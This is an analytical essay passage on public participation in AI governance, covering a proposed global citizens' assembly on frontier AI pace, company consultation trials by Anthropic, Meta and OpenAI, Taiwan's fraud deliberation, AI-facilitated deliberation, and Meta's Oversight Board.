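These steps assume that a company or government is willing to hand over a decision. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would consider the pace of frontier AI, which is a wider question than access, though a common pace would also affect when anyone gets a new model. They had already called for random selection in 2023 in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, written with Andrew Sorota.

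Their argument starts with a race between companies inside a larger race between the US and Chinese governments. In both, each competitor fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending that race would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare. The invented payoffs below show how this applies to AI from one country's point of view.

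| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better if *q* is more than two thirds. A country that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to slow down will race, although both countries would be better off slowing down together. Good evidence that the rival is keeping its word would be enough to change that decision, without a world government to force it.

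According to Landemore and Tang, that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators the companies hire could supply only the verification. An assembly independent of companies and states could be a more credible witness. Its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would presumably have to hear evaluators' reports and say publicly who was keeping to the agreed pace.

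The argument depends on the payoffs. If a lead over a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* however trustworthy the rival is. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and no witness can solve it. President Trump seems to see the race this way. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead may ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. A government that does not believe this will not change its policy just because an assembly asks it to.

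Tang's own comparison points to the same weakness. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang argues that voluntary pledges to protect the ozone layer achieved little until the Montreal Protocol set a date for ending the use of harmful chemicals. But governments negotiated that treaty, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An assembly can recommend such restrictions but cannot enforce them.

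Landemore's essay of August 2026 gives a fuller plan for worldwide deliberation about what AI is for. AI companies would first consult their users through their own models and produce a draft within months. People from different countries would then debate it online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that the United Nations might convene. The resulting document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Landemore expects that countries that refuse to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and chip-supply arrangements.

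These penalties would deter a small country more than they would deter the United States, which controls much of the supply of chips. Landemore accepts that a consultation through AI products would have limited legitimacy, because their users may not be representative, but notes that many respected constitutions began by excluding women and were corrected later. Those corrections often took more than a century.

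A global assembly's mandate is also open to challenge. Nobody has a list of the world's inhabitants to draw members from, and in some countries members could not safely disagree with their government. Even a perfect lottery for 1,000 seats would give about 40 to the United States and 170 to China. This treats people equally, but many Americans would object to taking instructions from such a body, and the US Congress would probably object more strongly.

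DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts that global ones produce anything specific enough to enforce. It cites the 2022 global assembly on climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements. One began "The Paris Agreement is humanity's best chance", which a government could endorse without closing any power stations.

Supporters are nevertheless building the institutions. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a permanent global assembly that would begin with climate, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for citizens' deliberation to be part of international AI governance. A first global assembly on AI would do better to take up a narrow question than to decide how fast all frontier AI should advance. It could, for instance, decide how much notice a hospital abroad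 should get before a company or government cuts off its access to a model. Companies could write that notice period into their contracts without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to trust each other, though a contract would not override a government's order.

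## What public processes on AI have changed so far

No public process has yet had binding power over the release of an AI model. Companies, universities and governments have run trials since 2022, some with more than a thousand participants. Nearly all asked how an AI product should behave or how the law should treat it, and left the sponsor or the government free to ignore the answers. That puts them at democracy level 1 at most, where the public advises and the authority decides.

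### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing between answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, asked Americans what such a list should contain. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

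Participants used a version of Polis, an opinion-mapping website, and normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution cannot achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Presumably they would also have removed a statement about who may use the model, as something a constitution cannot achieve.

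Software then divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

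*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a group that votes as a bloc, since a statement that everyone in one group likes fails if half of the other group dislikes it. But it doesn't protect a small minority spread across both groups.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the company's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model, 72.4 for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model showed less social bias in all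 nine categories tested.

On political survey questions, the answers of the model trained on the public's constitution were 2 to 3 points less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. A model can therefore follow the public's rules without answering as the public would. Huang and colleagues also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

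Both were research models. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one clause on disability from the public's list to train a model it released. They describe the trial as a move from level 0 to level 1. If Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, the trial could have reached level 2.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held several forums on AI.

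| Date | Question, in substance | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | What principles should guide how chatbots treat users? | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| October 2024 | How personal and proactive should AI agents be? | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| November 2025 | How should people use AI agents? | 503 in India and the United States |
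| November 2025 | What may AI glasses record, and who should make the rules? | 550 in India and the United States |

The forums use a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing that outside advisers have checked, discuss proposals in small groups by video, question experts, and answer the survey again. The output is a set of before-and-after survey results, because participants do not write a common recommendation.

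For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels in four countries that Meta had chosen. Fewer than one in ten took part. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) weights the answers by age, sex and education and treats the results as valid for each country's whole population. That is optimistic, because neither weighting nor quotas can make volunteers resemble the people who stayed away. The 1,108 people in the control group, who answered the surveys without deliberating, had also said they were interested. Comparing participants with them helps to isolate the effect of the discussion but does not make the results representative.

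Participants became stricter about privacy. Support for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell by 7 to 11 points in every country. By the end, between 78 and 88 per cent accepted the use of past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their history.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing notifications to users, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style for AI agents. These are real product decisions, but Meta does not say what it would have done without the forum. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose which advertisements to show them, and in most countries they could not opt out. This did not contradict the forum's results, because the forum had not asked about advertising, but participants could not add the question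 to the agenda.

The later forums have led to even fewer documented changes. After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab would call participants from all past forums to tell them what had happened. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says that participants supported personalised agents with user controls but does not name any decision that changed as a result.

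The forum on AI agents in November 2025 had five more sponsors: Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and wanted to give final approval for riskier ones, such as financial transactions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* again lists findings but no changes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. All the forums are at level 1.

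### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One project, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), asked Americans how an AI assistant should answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants wrote answers online and voted on one another's. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules, which experts and members of the public then revised. A run of the process took two weeks, involved about 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. The final rules had the support of 75 to 81 per cent of participants.

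This is much cheaper than an assembly, but participants never met and had much less time to think. OpenAI had funded the methods without promising to adopt any of the rules, so the project was at level 1 at best. In January 2024 the company announced a team to build on the grants.

In its own trial in August 2025, OpenAI asked people how its models should behave in situations where people's values differ. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

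Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences, because the reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences and its rankings could have matched the participants' for that reason.

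After internal reviews, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. This trial was also level 1, though it is one of the few company trials that led directly to changes in published rules.

### Global Dialogues

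The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI with people in many countries. The sixth round asked more than a thousand participants how far they would trust AI agents to act for them. According to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, AI was already part of participants' daily lives, but they remained cautious about letting it act on its own.

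The organisation does not control a frontier model. It passed the findings as advice to the six companies' forum on agents, which was itself advisory. Even level 1 is therefore a generous grade. The advantage of the series is its frequent rounds, so an organiser could add a question about access without starting a new project.

### Trials by public bodies

The EPFL AI Center's assembly considered how society should govern AI. Its 40 members worked from a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and wrote 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre offers the report to policymakers as a "compass". A public university cannot make law, so the assembly is level 1 if a ministry takes up the proposals and level 0 otherwise.

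Taiwan's digital ministry had more power to act. In March 2024 it asked the public how to deal with online fraud and false information, much of it made with AI. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected a group that resembled the population. More than 450 people, including 120 practitioners, met online in groups of ten with an AI facilitator, according to a transcript on SayIt, an archive of speeches and meetings. Participants supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to do this.

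This is probably the clearest case of a public deliberation on AI that preceded binding rules. It was still level 1, because the ministry and the legislature could have ignored the result. Fake advertisements using Taiwanese celebrities' faces had also angered many people, so a similar law might have passed anyway.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on Colorado's AI Act, which covers automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. The lab reports that it compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. With only 52 people, the Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 points, so legislators cannot tell from it whether a proposal has majority support unless opinion is very lopsided.

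Two other exercises took place in 2026. The University of Edinburgh convened an assembly of stakeholders, which called for a standing citizens' assembly, but this is still only a recommendation. In November, a European Commission citizens' panel finished its third and last session, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel discussed democratic resilience, but the Commission could use the same format to ask citizens who should have access to the platform it is preparing with ENISA for testing advanced models.

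### What participants said about access and control

None of these trials asked participants who should be able to use a frontier model or download its weights. When participants called for openness, they usually meant that a chatbot should say it is a machine and tell users what it remembers about them.

The closest evidence on who should decide comes from the forum on AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 American participants who should decide how people use such glasses in public. Participants could support more than one answer.

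| Who should decide | Support before, per cent | Support after | "Don't know" before | "Don't know" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2 | 67.9 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Governments | 31.6 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Companies | 22.7 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 21.5 | 19.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Nobody; there should be no rules | 35.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

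Support for both individual choice and government rose after deliberation. In both rows, though, the rise is almost the same size as the fall in "don't know", and the average scores did not change significantly. It seems that undecided people made up their minds and few others changed sides. The fall in support for having no rules is a real shift, because opposition to that option rose from 47.9 to 64.5 per cent.

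Participants gave a different answer for workplaces and schools. After deliberation, 80.4 per cent wanted the institution to decide, up from 62.7 per cent before. People apparently prefer to leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the place where the glasses are used. That preference is hard to apply to model releases, since no school or employer is responsible for everyone a published model might affect. The result does suggest that people would distinguish between kinds of access if asked. Companies received little support in any setting, even though a company had organised the forum.

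After taking part in the project OpenAI funded, more people said that the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions than before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who have just spent time giving their opinions have a reason to think those opinions are useful.

Views on markets changed less. In December 2024, vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group that uses Polis, held a workshop where participants discussed five statements on regulating AI. Only 30 per cent changed their position on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

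Deliberation also seems to make people like AI more. The Stanford lab compared ten national samples from Meta's forums and the industry-wide forum, and in all ten a larger share of participants saw AI as good for their lives afterwards. The increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States the share rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent in 2025, but that was still 7.2 points lower than at the end of the 2023 forum. Learning about a technology may simply reduce people's fear of it, but a company that sells AI has an interest in this effect.

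It is hard to find out what changed people's minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measures how opinions changed overall in Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality and its 2023 forum on chatbots. It could not identify which arguments changed them because the transcripts did not match the survey questions cleanly.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Researchers have tested whether AI can do some of the work of human facilitators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known experiment, the "Habermas Machine" (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

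Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after only exchanging opinions. A virtual assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, gave similar results.

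A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The system does not check facts, and members never talk to one another. A statement most people like, such as "Access should be fair and safe", may be too vague to apply.

A later test used AI earlier in the process, to help people think before they met. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared this with two other conditions. Opinions within groups moved closer together after discussion in all three conditions, but most among people who had prepared with the AI. The average direction of opinion change was the same in all three, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone.

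That is reassuring about a crude bias, such as an AI that makes everyone more favourable to regulation. But an AI could push people on opposite sides towards the middle without changing the average, and a compromise is not always the best rule. In addition, the measure of convergence was the distance between each group's two most extreme members, so one person softening their view could change the result even if nobody else's view changed.

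Stanford has used an AI platform in real forums to manage the queue of speakers, encourage quiet members and step in when someone is rude. In the 2025 forum on glasses, 56.5 per cent of the American participants also used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing. The control group did not deliberate, so nobody can tell whether the software made the discussion better or worse than a human facilitator would have.

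### Participation for show

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultations that lend approval to decisions a company has already made. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of it in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). Subramonian and colleagues describe the same complaint in community science, where projects often ignore local knowledge, give the public no say in the research questions and leave institutions unchanged.

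Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), see promise in participation but worry that companies will co-opt it, and they want organisers to say who mainly benefits. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation inside companies. The interviewees described it as expensive, scattered between teams and poorly rewarded. The researchers concluded that it gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Twelve interviews are a small sample, and most of the trials above came later.

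Ovadya and colleagues reply that the early trials are imperfect but build "organizational knowledge and capacity", and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A company that has never turned public input into a training rule would probably do it badly if the result were binding. Their view deserves some caution because two of them worked at Meta and a third at Remesh, whose software runs such consultations.

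Several trials support the organisers. In a 2023 essay for *WIRED*, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (2023), Ovadya noted that Meta had publicly committed to repeating its forum on virtual reality for generative AI. Meta kept that promise, and two years later five other companies joined in. OpenAI went from funding outsiders to changing its own rules in about two years. Anthropic learned how to turn public statements into training principles and used one of them in a product.

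Other facts support the critics. Meta was already selling AI glasses when it asked the public who should make the rules for them. OpenAI chose the requests that participants saw. Meta has not named any change that resulted from the 2024 forum or the six companies' forum. Most importantly, no company trial has gone beyond level 1. If the aim were to build capacity for binding decisions, one of these companies should have tried level 2 by now on a minor question, such as how often a chatbot must remind users that it is a machine.

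These trials have improved the methods for involving the public, as their organisers say, but the critics are right that they have not shifted power, least of all over access to advanced AI. The most convincing evidence against the critics would be a company carrying out a public decision that it had opposed, and none of the companies has reported doing so.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the one body that can regularly overrule a large technology company, and it is a panel of experts rather than a public assembly. It began work in 2020 and has about twenty members, including lawyers, journalists and former politicians. The board decides whether individual posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta had set no end date.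 Meta then set the suspension at two years.

The board's power is limited to individual cases. Meta treats its recommendations on general rules as "an additional and important input", according to a 2023 company report. Ovadya and colleagues therefore put this advice at only level 1, compared with level 4 for the board's power over posts. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the board criticised Meta for making these changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

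The board also does not represent the public. Meta chose its first co-chairs, who selected the other early members together with the company, and Meta funds it through a trust. The Community Forums have almost the opposite design, with members who resemble the population but cannot decide anything.

For access to AI, a similar board would be most useful for appeals. If Anthropic or OpenAI refused a security researcher access, the board could independently review the documents in that one case, and the company could carry out its decision the same day. The board's members would not need to resemble the population, as long as they applied rules written by a more representative body. But such a board could do little about a release, because the people it affects, such as a hospital's patients, have not been refused anything and so have nothing to appeal.
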